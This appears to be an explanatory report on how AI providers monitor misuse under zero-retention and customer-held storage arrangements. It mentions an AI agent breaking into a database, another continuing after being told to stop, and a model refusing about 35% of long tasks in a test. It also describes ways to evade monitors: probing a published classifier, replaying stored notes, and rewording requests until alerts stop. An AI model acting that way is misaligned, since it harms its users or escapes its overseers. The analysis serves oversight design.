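Privacy and security conflict over whether to publish the classifier. If the provider publishes it, customers can inspect it, but attackers can also download it and practise until their prompts get through. If the provider keeps it secret, customers have only the provider's word that it looks only for malware. An independent auditor could inspect the classifier in confidence and publish its fingerprint for the customer's software to check. That seems a reasonable compromise, though the auditor would have to repeat the work after every update, and new jailbreaks can make updates urgent.

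In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that sealed hardware can support strong safeguards without staff routinely reading users' data. He leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, so he has a stake in this conclusion, but he lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems.

### Remembering earlier sessions

A classifier that loses all its data when the memory is wiped can't link sessions, just like any other per-request screening. To link them, it needs storage that lasts and a way to identify related requests.

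The memory is the easier part. Before wiping a session, the software can encrypt its notes with a key that only approved software in sealed hardware can use, then store them on an ordinary disk. But the operator controls the disk and could replace the notes with an old copy. Suppose the notes record that a user has obtained four of the five components of an attack. The operator could keep restoring those notes, submit a test request for a different component each time, and learn from the alerts which one was missing. The system therefore needs a tamper-proof counter that goes up with every change to the notes, so the software can reject old copies.

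Updates cause another problem. If only one exact version of the software can open the notes, the first update makes everyone's history unreadable. If later versions can open them too, a customer who approved one version is also trusting whatever the provider installs later. Customers could insist on approving each new version, but a customer who wanted to hide something could then refuse the update and keep the old classifier.

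Linking requests also requires a stable identity, which some sealed systems deliberately remove. Apple sends requests through relays run by other companies so that its servers can't tell who sent them. Its access tokens carry eight bits of fraud-detection data. Apple has not disclosed what these bits mean, but they allow only 256 values, enough for a rough reputation score but far too few to identify a user. This makes cross-session monitoring very difficult. However, Apple's service mostly does short jobs, such as summarising messages, and an attacker gains much less from those than from a frontier model that can work for days.

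Business customers already have accounts for billing. The customer's software could add a scrambled code for the employee to each encrypted request, where only the sealed monitor would read it. The provider would learn the code only if the monitor raised an alert, and only the customer could match it to a name.

| What the sealed monitor has | What it could detect | What it costs in privacy |
|---|---|---|
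| The current request only | Requests that look suspicious by themselves | The provider learns the category and severity of each alert |
| Memory for one long session | A harmful project split up within one agent's task | The text or notes survive for hours or days |
| Lasting memory and a code for each user | A project spread over one user's sessions | Anyone who breaks the seal gets a user's history, and the provider learns which code raised the alert |
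| Memory shared by all accounts | Several accounts working together | One failure could expose many customers at once |

The monitor can reduce these drawbacks by storing less. It could keep a list of components for each user, as Magnet does, and delete the text. To detect coordinated accounts, it would have to work more like the monitor that Brown and colleagues built, which compares the wording of conversations from different accounts. A bank that bought sealed processing to keep its data separate might well refuse to have its most suspicious-looking prompts stored alongside those of other customers.

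Even with a good sealed monitor, the provider still has to decide what to do after an alert. Most flagged accounts will probably be innocent, and the provider has no text to help it tell which ones are. A hospital can look up the prompts in its own records and explain that the employee was testing its defences, but the people behind the disguised virus-research platform could have sent an equally plausible explanation.

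One solution is to let the monitor release the text itself in the worst cases. In 2025, OpenAI described plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even it couldn't read them, but said that threats to life and other serious misuse might still go to a small team of human reviewers. Such an exception would help reviewers clear innocent people as well as catch attackers, but users' privacy would then depend on how the software defined "serious". To make the exception easier to trust, the provider could have the sealed software publish a signed count of how often it released text, which would reveal a sudden widening of the rules.

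### Does OpenAI's Private Inference include monitoring?

OpenAI announced Private Inference at its developer conference in September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers in November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that customers' prompts and responses stay encrypted while the model processes them in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's product page described Private Inference as an alpha, or early test version, and gave no price.

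Private Inference is one half of a package called Private Intelligence. The other half, ZDR with Private Safety Processing, lets OpenAI's automated systems scan records that the customer stores. The product page lists the two as separate components, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026) that OpenAI had not disclosed how Private Inference works. It is therefore unclear whether any classifier runs inside the sealed hardware, or whether a customer can have Private Inference without Private Safety Processing.

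OpenAI already checks individual requests from ZDR customers and blocks some of them, which suggests that some screening will continue. If only the sealed hardware can read a prompt, OpenAI has to run those checks inside the hardware, have the customer run them, or drop them. Dropping them would be odd, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that even checking every request separately might miss serious risks.

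Cross-session monitoring depends more on whether customers can buy the two halves separately. A customer with both could have a searchable record in its own storage, even though the sealed hardware wiped its memory after each answer. If a customer bought only Private Inference, OpenAI might have less information than it does now under ZDR, because it would keep classifier results only if the sealed software released them.

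The number of customers was still small in November, and OpenAI was trying to get more of the necessary hardware. It has also advertised for engineers to build private processing for ChatGPT and future consumer devices, as well as the API. A hospital can keep its own copy of what its staff ask and check it after an alert, but a person using ChatGPT at home has no employer to do that. Any cross-session monitoring of home users would have to rely on memory inside the sealed hardware or on records that the user could delete.

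## Safety exceptions to zero-retention promises

Sealed hardware can prevent a provider from ever seeing a prompt, but under an ordinary ZDR contract the provider's systems process every prompt in readable form to answer it. The contract usually includes safety exceptions that let the provider keep some of that text, and these exceptions largely determine what an investigator can find on a ZDR account.

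OpenAI and Anthropic had four main exceptions between them in late 2026.

| Exception | Trigger | What the company keeps | Who may read it | Warning to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-abuse images (OpenAI) | A classifier flags an uploaded image | The image | OpenAI's reviewers | None promised |
| Flagged sessions (Anthropic) | An automated safety system flags a session | Its prompts and responses, for up to two years | Not stated for ZDR customers | None promised |
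| Safety Retention (OpenAI) | OpenAI suspects severe misuse, and a classifier then flags a request | The flagged text, for an unstated period | OpenAI's reviewers | In writing, in advance |
| Covered Models rule (Anthropic) | The customer uses one of Anthropic's most capable models | All prompts and responses, for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, mainly after a flag | A published rule |

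Both companies may also keep text when a court order or law requires it. Neither describes a way to appeal a decision to keep text. Customers of OpenAI's newer scanning system, Private Safety Processing, can contest an enforcement decision by sharing prompts from their own records, but only if they haven't deleted them.

### Images of child abuse

OpenAI scans images and files as customers upload them. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image so that a person can review it, even under zero data retention.

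US law requires a provider that learns of child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Since 2024, the provider has had to preserve what it reported for a year, up from 90 days. OpenAI chooses to scan for this material, but it must report any it finds.

This exception suits its purpose because a single image can be the whole offence, so a classifier can recognise it without earlier requests. But the exception also reduces privacy. If a hospital with ZDR uploads a photograph of a child's injuries and the classifier wrongly flags it, someone at OpenAI will look at the photograph.

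### Anthropic's flagged sessions

Anthropic's exception covers any kind of misuse its automated systems screen for. Under its December 2026 documentation, Anthropic may keep the prompts and responses from a flagged chat or session for up to two years, whatever retention arrangement the customer has.

The December documentation gives no retention period for classifier scores, so a ZDR customer can't tell from it whether the seven-year period in Anthropic's June terms still applies.

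One flag can preserve a lot of text, since a single request may contain everything the user has said so far in a conversation, or most of what an agent has done over several hours. This text could be enough to show a reviewer what the user was trying to do. It will not include anything from earlier sessions, which Anthropic has already deleted.

### OpenAI's Safety Retention

Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer on particular models if this is reasonably necessary "to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It must notify the customer in writing beforehand. When the customer then uses those models, OpenAI may keep any text that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. The customer's other requests stay under ZDR.

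Under Safety Retention, reviewers can read the flagged prompts as well as their scores, which helps them both identify misuse and clear users who were wrongly flagged. OpenAI can also impose a milder arrangement called Private Retention, in which automated systems scan encrypted logs that its staff can't read unless the law requires it.

### What a flag can miss

An exception that depends on a flag keeps only what per-request screening has already noticed. The patient attacker's 20 requests each look nearly harmless. If each has a 1% chance of raising a flag, the chance that at least one of them does is:

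1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

The provider therefore keeps none of the attacker's text about four times in five. When it does keep something, it usually keeps just one of the 20 requests, such as a question about scanning a network.

The provider could flag more requests by lowering its threshold. If each of the attacker's requests had a 10% chance of being flagged, the provider would flag at least one of them 88% of the time and retain two on average. But the lower threshold would also flag more innocent requests. For the writing assistant that handles 1.2 million requests a month, flagging even 1% of innocent requests would mean retaining 12,000 innocent texts a month to get two of the attacker's.

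Classifiers also fail, and then the exception retains nothing. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous biology requests were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for the outside companies it pays to rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

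Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could search them later with a newer model. Excluding deliberate tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. It couldn't have run this search if it had kept only flagged text. This is good evidence for keeping unflagged text, even though the people involved were contractors rather than ZDR customers and the search found nothing serious.

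### Who hears the warning?

The written notice before Safety Retention protects honest customers. A law firm that receives it can move its privileged work to another model before anyone at OpenAI can read it.

A customer that is itself misusing the model can respond to the notice by stopping or switching to another model. The operators of the disguised virus-research platform, for example, could have moved to another provider or an open-weight model the same day. OpenAI would already have deleted the earlier text under ZDR, and it would probably see little of interest after the notice. The notice might still end the misuse of OpenAI's model, but nobody outside the project would learn what it was.

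The notice does much less harm when the misuser is one of the customer's users. A phisher among the writing assistant's 40,000 users would not see a letter to the company that runs the app. A thief using a stolen key wouldn't see it either, unless he could also read the owner's email. Contracts or the GDPR would require some companies to tell their users about the change, but a general announcement that OpenAI may keep flagged text would not show the phisher that anyone suspects him.

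Police can sometimes get a judge's permission to delay telling a suspect about a search. An AI provider has no judge to ask, so if it could keep text without notice, customers would have to trust it not to do so too often. Anthropic's exception for flagged sessions already requires this trust. Customers know the exception exists, but Anthropic doesn't promise to tell them when it uses it.

### The rule of 9 June

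On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners, and required 30 days of data retention for both on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gave the purpose as trust and safety. The rule applied to all use of the two models, so it covered harmless-looking requests that a flag would miss, as well as everything that innocent customers wrote. Suspects received no special warning because the same rule applied to everyone.

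The rule affected only organisations with ZDR, because Anthropic already kept text from consumers and from businesses on ordinary terms. Organisations with ZDR could keep it on Anthropic's older models but had to turn retention on to use the new ones. If they tried to use a new model without retention, the API returned an error.

Anthropic promised not to train models on the retained text and said that its staff could not read it by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation, for instance after a flag, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Even in June, when Anthropic required retention, the text from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's agent platform stayed with the cloud company.

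Some large customers refused. The day after the launch, Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 for work, although it sold the model on its own cloud, according to *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026).

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, also declined. Its tests are useful only if the puzzles stay secret, since a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without reasoning. ARC Prize therefore requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider whose models it tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that the foundation would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 under the retention rule, but would publish results if it could test the model without handing over its questions. Anthropic had already promised not to train on the text, but ARC Prize evidently did not accept that promise as a substitute for deletion.

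### What customers objected to

Many customers complained that Anthropic had changed a deal they had already made. In June, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. A bank that had negotiated ZDR might have promised its own clients that no AI company would store their data, and it could keep that promise only by staying on older models.

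Customers in regulated industries worried about their confidentiality rules, the work of rewriting contracts, and whether Anthropic's monitoring would meet their regulators' standards. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that such firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate the GDPR. The GDPR does not generally ban storing proprietary data, though a firm's own contracts might.

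Developers worried about how much text the rule covered. In the Hacker News thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a commenter replying to lebovic pointed out that a coding agent can send a company's entire codebase to the model as it works. The commenter also noticed that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases" and concluded that it could keep data for as long as it wanted. That conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic limited the exceptions to flagged text and legal duties. But 30 days was a minimum, and Anthropic could keep flagged text for two years.

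Anthropic also decides what gets flagged. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from late August, objected that neither company had disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe, so customers couldn't predict when Anthropic's employees might read their prompts. It argued that large cloud companies, by comparison, usually look at customers' data only when a warrant, court order or similar legal process requires it. It also complained that neither company had published an independent audit of its new design, and raised the risks of hacking and court orders.

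Other customers supported the rule. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* includes statements praising Anthropic's approach from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Stripe's security chief singled out Anthropic's openness about how it handles data. Anthropic published these statements with the rule, so they are not a random sample of customers' views. But security chiefs have reasons to like monitoring, because it can reveal that someone has stolen their company's keys.

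### Two announcements in August

In a 186-page risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic predicted that required retention would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

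Anthropic gave a second reason for the rule in its risk report. According to rud.is, Anthropic had seen attackers use stolen accounts or API keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is more direct evidence than Anthropic gave in its September threat report, where it mostly didn't say which records had led to a detection. But "several" is vague, and the company didn't say how long it had needed to keep the text. Thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic also listed the retention policy among the benefits of having a company like itself at the frontier of AI.

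Five days later, on 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. Without naming Anthropic, it said that some recent models had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' obligations.

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the risk. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. OpenAI responded with Private Safety Processing, which scans text that the customer stores or that only the customer's key can unlock. But by November, OpenAI had also reserved the right in its terms to withdraw ZDR from specific customers through Safety Retention.

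On 20 August, the day after OpenAI's post, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let customers hold the required records themselves. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, pointed out that moving a mandatory copy does not abolish it.

### The change of 1 September

Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can store its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems scan them. Until the system was ready, Anthropic would let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR.

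Many readers could have concluded that the 30-day requirement was gone. Willing's headline said that Anthropic had dropped it, although her article described the customer-held storage. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated Anthropic's description of the new protections as equivalent to zero retention. The Stack stated more clearly that customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. In November, when customers could start using their own storage, Bonifacic (2026) used a more accurate verb in the headline *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

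According to its December 2026 documentation, Anthropic still requires 30-day retention for all six Covered Models. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is one way for eligible customers to meet that requirement.

| How a business uses Claude Fable 5.2 | Is there a 30-day record? | Who holds it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | Yes | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on platforms they run |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer-owned storage | Yes | The customer |
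| Interim ZDR | No, apart from flagged text | Nobody |

The interim arrangement is the exception to the rule. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it covers the three Fable models but not Mythos, and it applies only to a customer's internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may also extend it to their eligible business customers. Anthropic may change or withdraw the arrangement, for example in response to misuse. Real-time classifiers still check every request.

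It is odd that Anthropic agreed to do without stored records after calling them essential in August. It probably accepted some loss of detection to keep these customers while it finished the new system. It may have judged that a bank's internal tools carried little risk, which would fit the limit to internal use, but a bank's key can be stolen too, and Anthropic had given stolen keys as a reason for the rule. In November it extended the arrangement to Fable 5.2, then its newest general model.

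### Could Anthropic have kept its rule alone?

Anthropic announced the change 84 days after the original rule took effect. This looks like the outcome Anthropic had warned about in the risk report, where a company that requires retention loses business to rivals that don't.

A safety exception gives customers an incentive to leave. If storing prompts lets a provider stop someone from making a biological weapon, nearly all of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers, while the provider loses sales and its customers lose privacy. If a rival sells an equally good model without the exception, some customers will switch. Misusers might switch too, which would reduce the benefit to the public.

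The timing suggests OpenAI's promise did not cause Anthropic's change. Anthropic designed the new system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It could hardly have done that in the one day between OpenAI's post and the Reuters report. Pressure from its own customers is a better explanation, though their complaints probably mattered more because they could buy from OpenAI instead.

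The effect of the retention rule is also hard to separate from the effects of these models' other problems. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reported that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but they may have had several reasons.

- Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide on 12 June after a US government directive, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Evaluates Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.
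- Fable 5's safeguards got in the way of ordinary work. On one test of long tasks, evaluators reported that it refused about 35% of them.
- Customers complained about the price. On 1 September, Anthropic also cut the cost of having the model reuse text it had already processed by 75%.

Nobody has published figures that would show how many customers left because of retention alone.

Anthropic kept the 30-day record and the automated monitoring but let customers take over the storage and the human review, the two things they seem to have cared about most. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the security chief of the bank Wells Fargo, who said that his industry needed these safeguards. Anthropic also found that customers generally understood the security value of retention even when they couldn't accept Anthropic storing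 the data. Monitoring that catches stolen keys protects the paying customer, so a provider can sell it as a benefit.

Monitoring for weapons projects is harder to sell this way, but a provider can run it on the same records. That may be why both companies moved towards customer-held storage instead of competing to keep as little data as possible. But Anthropic required a record for its most capable models, apart from the interim arrangement, while OpenAI's November terms still listed plain ZDR as a separate option for approved customers.

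There is little evidence yet on whether Anthropic's requirement reduces misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) links the lack of cyber misuse on Fable and Mythos to their safeguards, but misusers may also have avoided models that kept records. The models were on sale for less than three of the nine months the report covers. Unless Anthropic can show that the records caught something the classifiers missed, it will struggle to defend the requirement to a customer who can get a similar model without it.

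The duty to report child-abuse images binds every American provider, so a customer can't escape it by moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, and neither company loses sales by complying. A law that required 30-day records for the most capable models would also remove the commercial disadvantage of keeping them. But it would take away the option of zero retention for those models, which lawyers and hospitals have good reasons to want, and it would do nothing about people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

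## Provider monitoring of records the customer stores

With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer controls the storage that holds its prompts and responses. The provider's software scans these records for misuse, but the provider's staff normally can't open them. OpenAI began introducing its system to API customers on 22 September 2026, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's technical guide by the consultancy Convective. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic opened its system as a public beta in November.

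### One request under Private Safety Processing

Suppose a thief steals an API key from an insurance company and uses it to plan a break-in elsewhere. In one request, he asks for a script that copies a database slowly enough to avoid alarms. The insurer has ZDR with Private Safety Processing.

1. OpenAI's ordinary classifiers check the request in readable form and let it through, because database administrators also have innocent reasons to copy data slowly. The model answers.
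2. The system decides whether to store the exchange. It does so if a safety classifier refers the exchange or a sampling policy happens to select it.
3. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the insurer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, with an expiry date 30 days away. The insurer must configure its storage so that nothing deletes the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
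4. Automated systems later examine the record alongside related ones. If the insurer uses a customer-managed key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.
5. If the systems find a pattern of misuse, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert. The insurer receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to restrict the account. The insurer investigates, finds that no employee sent the request, and replaces the key.

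In step 4, the scanner needs the insurer's permission to decrypt. Cloud companies' key services usually don't release a customer's main key. Each record has its own key, encrypted with the main key, and the service decrypts that key for any software the customer has authorised. The customer can see a log of decryption requests and can withdraw the authorisation at any time. OpenAI's scanner presumably works similarly.

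Step 2 limits what the system can detect, because OpenAI can't later scan an exchange that nobody stored. If the sampling policy selected 5% of requests, the patient attacker in the earlier calculation would leave, on average, one stored request out of 20. The odds of misuse would rise only from 1 in a million to 2 in a million. The network of fake dating apps would have left about 118,000 stored messages out of 2.36 million. Sampling therefore helps against large operations but is nearly useless against a careful individual.

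Classifier referrals could do better, because the threshold for referring a request can be much lower than the threshold for blocking one. If the classifier referred half of the patient attacker's requests, the ten stored records would bring the odds to about 1 to 1,000. A low threshold would also lead to a lot of innocent text being stored, but that matters less for privacy when the text stays with the customer. OpenAI did not give the threshold or the sampling rate when it announced the system.

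### Private Retention on OpenAI's own systems

Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores the encrypted records itself, and its staff can read them only if the law requires it. For at least some features, OpenAI's November 2026 terms let it keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review.

OpenAI can impose either Private Retention or Safety Retention after written notice, but its terms don't require it to suspect severe misuse before imposing Private Retention. OpenAI could therefore use Private Retention for a customer that can't or won't set up its own storage.

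In August, OpenAI described a planned option in which it would store the text but only the customer would hold the encryption keys. The November terms commit OpenAI to encryption but don't state who controls the keys, and they refer customers to an appendix of OpenAI's technical white paper. The exception for legally required review suggests that OpenAI can decrypt the logs at least sometimes.

A court could order OpenAI to preserve these logs, as the New York court did with ordinary API logs. If the insurer stored the records instead, OpenAI would have only the index and the references. Private Retention is therefore clearly worse than self-storage for a customer worried about lawsuits against OpenAI.

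Private Retention also covers fewer features than ZDR. OpenAI's November terms list 13 API interfaces as eligible for ZDR, some with conditions, but only three as eligible for Private Retention. Private Retention excludes image generation and live voice conversations, among others.

### The same request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

If the insurer used Claude Fable 5.2 under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the thief's request would go to the insurer's storage as part of what Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data. Anthropic apparently stores every prompt and response this way, whether or not a classifier flags it, because its rule for Covered Models requires a 30-day record of everything. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data reaches the customer's storage.

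The Stack reported in September that customers could store the data under their own retention policies. But in December Anthropic still required 30 days of retention for Covered Models, so 30 days is probably the shortest period a customer can choose.

Anthropic's automated systems then analyse a rolling window of the insurer's traffic. According to Anthropic, they look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. The database script is little evidence of theft by itself, but if the same key has also sent requests about a company unconnected to the insurer, the systems may detect that the key was stolen.

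They then create a Safety Case, which is an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The insurer can collect it from its cloud storage or through an API and feed it into the software its security team uses for other alerts. The insurer's staff investigate, and nobody at Anthropic has to review the case.

Customer-owned storage, a customer-managed key and fully automated review are separate options that a customer has to choose individually. If a company moves its records to its own storage but leaves Anthropic's human review on, Anthropic's staff might still look at flagged text. A company can get something close to OpenAI's Private Retention by leaving its records with Anthropic, adding its own key and turning human review off.

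Amazon runs the monitoring on Bedrock, and Google runs it on the version of Claude that it manages. The data never leaves each company's environment. Pogorelec reported in November that support for Microsoft Foundry was coming soon.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage, reads, writes and data transfer. Suppose a customer makes a million requests a month, and each request and its response together average 100 kilobytes, for a total of 100 gigabytes. At 2 cents a gigabyte, storing them for a month costs $2. If the cloud company charges 9 cents for each gigabyte that leaves its network, scanning everything once costs $9, and scanning the whole 30-day window every day costs about $270 a month. Even that is small compared with what the customer would pay for the model.

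The loss of features may be a bigger drawback. Under the system, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and doesn't run sessions of Managed Agents, its service for hosting customers' agents. Customers who use their own key with a Covered Model also lose structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed format that other software can read. The arrangement doesn't cover uploaded files, and neither does Legacy ZDR.

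Anthropic's exception for flagged sessions is hard to reconcile with customer-held storage. Its December documentation did not exclude customers using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards from this exception. If the exception applies to them, Anthropic could keep its own copy of the text they most wanted to hold themselves.

| | OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, Private Retention | Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all three options |
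|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage, for 30 days | OpenAI's systems, normally for up to 30 days | The customer's Amazon or Google storage; 30 days for Covered Models |
| What goes in | Referred exchanges and a sample | Flagged exchanges and a sample, for at least some features | Apparently all prompts and responses |
| Keys | OpenAI's, plus the customer's if it chooses | Not stated in the terms | The customer's |
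| Human access at the provider | None, except to suspected child-abuse images | Only if the law requires it, or for suspected child-abuse images | None to the stored records |
| Alert | Category and severity to OpenAI; full alert to the customer | Category and severity to OpenAI, according to the August plan | A Safety Case without prompts or responses, to the customer |
| Enforcement | OpenAI, using the alert | OpenAI, using the alert | The customer investigates; Anthropic has not described its own role |
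| Excluded features | Those that ZDR excludes, such as file storage and batches | All but three API interfaces | Batches, Managed Agents, file storage; structured outputs with Covered Models |
| Cost | The customer supplies the storage | No separate charge stated | No charge from Anthropic; the customer pays its cloud company |

### When the customer is the misuser

Both systems work best when the customer is the victim. The insurer wants to know that someone has stolen its key. Anthropic's monitoring can also detect an AI agent exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database, and the insurer would want to know if one of its own agents had done that. OpenAI gives the similar example of an agent that continues after someone has told it to stop.

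If the customer itself is misusing the model, an alert goes to the people responsible for the misuse. The operators of the disguised virus-research platform could have read each Safety Case to learn which of their projects looked suspicious, then reworded their requests until the alerts stopped. An attacker inside a customer's security team could do the same. The people who tried to evade Brown and colleagues' monitor could see its scores, and they found ways to delay detection.

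OpenAI's main answer is that it also receives a signal and can use it to decide on enforcement. A signal of "biology, severity 4" might be enough to suspend an unknown start-up, but probably not a hospital. If OpenAI needs to read the text, it can use Safety Retention, but it has to warn the customer first.

Anthropic has published less about this problem. It announced that flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there", but did not explain what it would do if the customer ignored a flag. Because Anthropic keeps classifier results even under ZDR, it may still learn of some misuse from the checks on individual requests. It could also rely on the exception for flagged sessions, if that applies.

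Anthropic's strongest protection may be that it decides who is eligible. The large companies that helped design the system have security teams and a lot to lose. But Anthropic also wants to support products that other companies build for eligible customers, and each extra company between Anthropic and the user makes it harder to identify the user.

### Deleted records and withdrawn keys

A customer that controls its storage can delete the records, and one that controls the key can make them unreadable. OpenAI forbids early deletion and should be able to detect it easily from its index. If the index lists 600 records for an account and the scanner can open only 450, OpenAI knows that a quarter are missing, but not what they contained.

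An innocent customer can lose records too. An administrator might apply the wrong deletion rule to a storage folder, or a security team that suspects a break-in might revoke every key at once. OpenAI therefore has to decide how many missing records justify action. Its terms set no penalty for missing records, but they let OpenAI withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models and store that customer's records itself.

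Anthropic's check on an organisation's retention settings stops a customer from using Claude Fable 5 with storage turned off, but it doesn't prevent the customer from deleting stored records later. Anthropic did not address later deletion in its September announcement.

The providers could require customers to lock their storage. Large cloud companies offer a setting that prevents anyone, including the account's owner, from deleting a file before a chosen date. This would rarely conflict with data-protection law, because a company in Europe normally has a month to respond to a person's request for deletion, and by then a 30-day record would usually have expired. But locking the files doesn't prevent the customer from withdrawing the key. If the provider could prevent that as well, the key would no longer give the customer much control.

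The scanner could instead process each record soon after the customer stores it and keep only a short result, as Magnet does. If the customer deleted the text on the twentieth day, the provider would lose the details but could still add up the results. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who argues that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time. As the provider keeps more of this memory, the customer can erase less and the provider knows more about the customer's users.

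### One campaign in several customers' records

Both companies want to detect misuse that spreads across accounts. When each customer has separate storage, the companies have to compare records from organisations that chose this arrangement partly to keep their data apart.

Suppose the thief has stolen keys from four companies and sends five requests with each. The evidence in each company's records is too weak to trigger an alert, as it is when an attacker splits requests across cloud services. The provider can't add up the weak scores because they never leave the scanner.

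The scanner would detect the most misuse if each company's key service let it read all four companies' records together, as Brown and colleagues' monitor would. But the insurer's lawyers would want to know whether the scanner was comparing the insurer's text with a competitor's, and whether a mistake could put one company's information in another's alert.

A more private option is to compare numerical representations of suspicious requests instead of their text. This would be less reliable when each request in a campaign covers a different part of the job, since the requests might have little in common. Someone who obtained the representations could sometimes reconstruct much of the original text, so the provider would have to protect them almost as carefully as the prompts.

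Neither company said in its announcement whether or how it compares different customers' records. Anthropic could not make some comparisons on its own. If the thief uses one key on Anthropic's API, another on Amazon Bedrock and a third on the version of Claude that Google manages, three companies run the monitoring. According to Pogorelec, the entire data flow in the cloud versions stays with the cloud company, so Anthropic would have little ability to connect the three sets of records.

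Investigators could still trace the thief without exposing any other customer's prompts if the thief used the same network address with all the stolen keys, or if the insurer recognised the theft and reported it.

### Judging an alert without the text

A "cyber, severity 3" alert about the insurer could have been triggered by a thief, a dishonest employee, or the insurer's own security team testing its defences. The insurer can probably find out which in an afternoon by asking its staff.

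In August, Gogia said the two companies differed over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to keep the alert. A week later, Anthropic announced a system that also leaves the investigation to the customer. Gogia also observed that zero retention moves investigation to the customer without removing it, and this now applies to both companies.

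Large banks already have staff to review alerts about possible misuse and often prefer to do it themselves. A company with ten employees may have nobody who can judge whether a series of questions about viruses is dangerous. It might ignore the alert, or fire a graduate student to be safe.

The customer also needs the right records to investigate an alert, and OpenAI suggests using information from the customer's own systems. Gogia warns that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record of what a company's users did, and that OpenAI has never described it as one. Since OpenAI stores only referred exchanges and a sample, the harmless exchange that explains an alert may be missing. A company that expects to defend its users should probably keep its own complete log, but this partly defeats the purpose of ZDR if the company wanted no log to exist.

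OpenAI's appeal requires the customer to share the relevant text. The insurer's security team can send a few test prompts without much harm, but the process works badly for a law firm. If the alert concerns a client accused of hacking, the prompts that would clear the firm are privileged, and sharing them could harm the client. The appeal is therefore often hardest to use for the customers with the best reasons for ZDR.

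A dishonest customer can share only the prompts that make it look innocent. OpenAI could reduce this problem by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each record in its index. A customer could then prove that a prompt was genuine, and OpenAI could see how many related records the customer had left out. Neither the terms nor the August announcement includes such a check.

The person who wrote the prompts may have no say. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with their customer, the insurer, so an employee whom the insurer wrongly suspects has to appeal to the insurer. Any human review that European law requires will be of little use unless the insurer looks up the stored text.

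### Can outsiders check the scanner?

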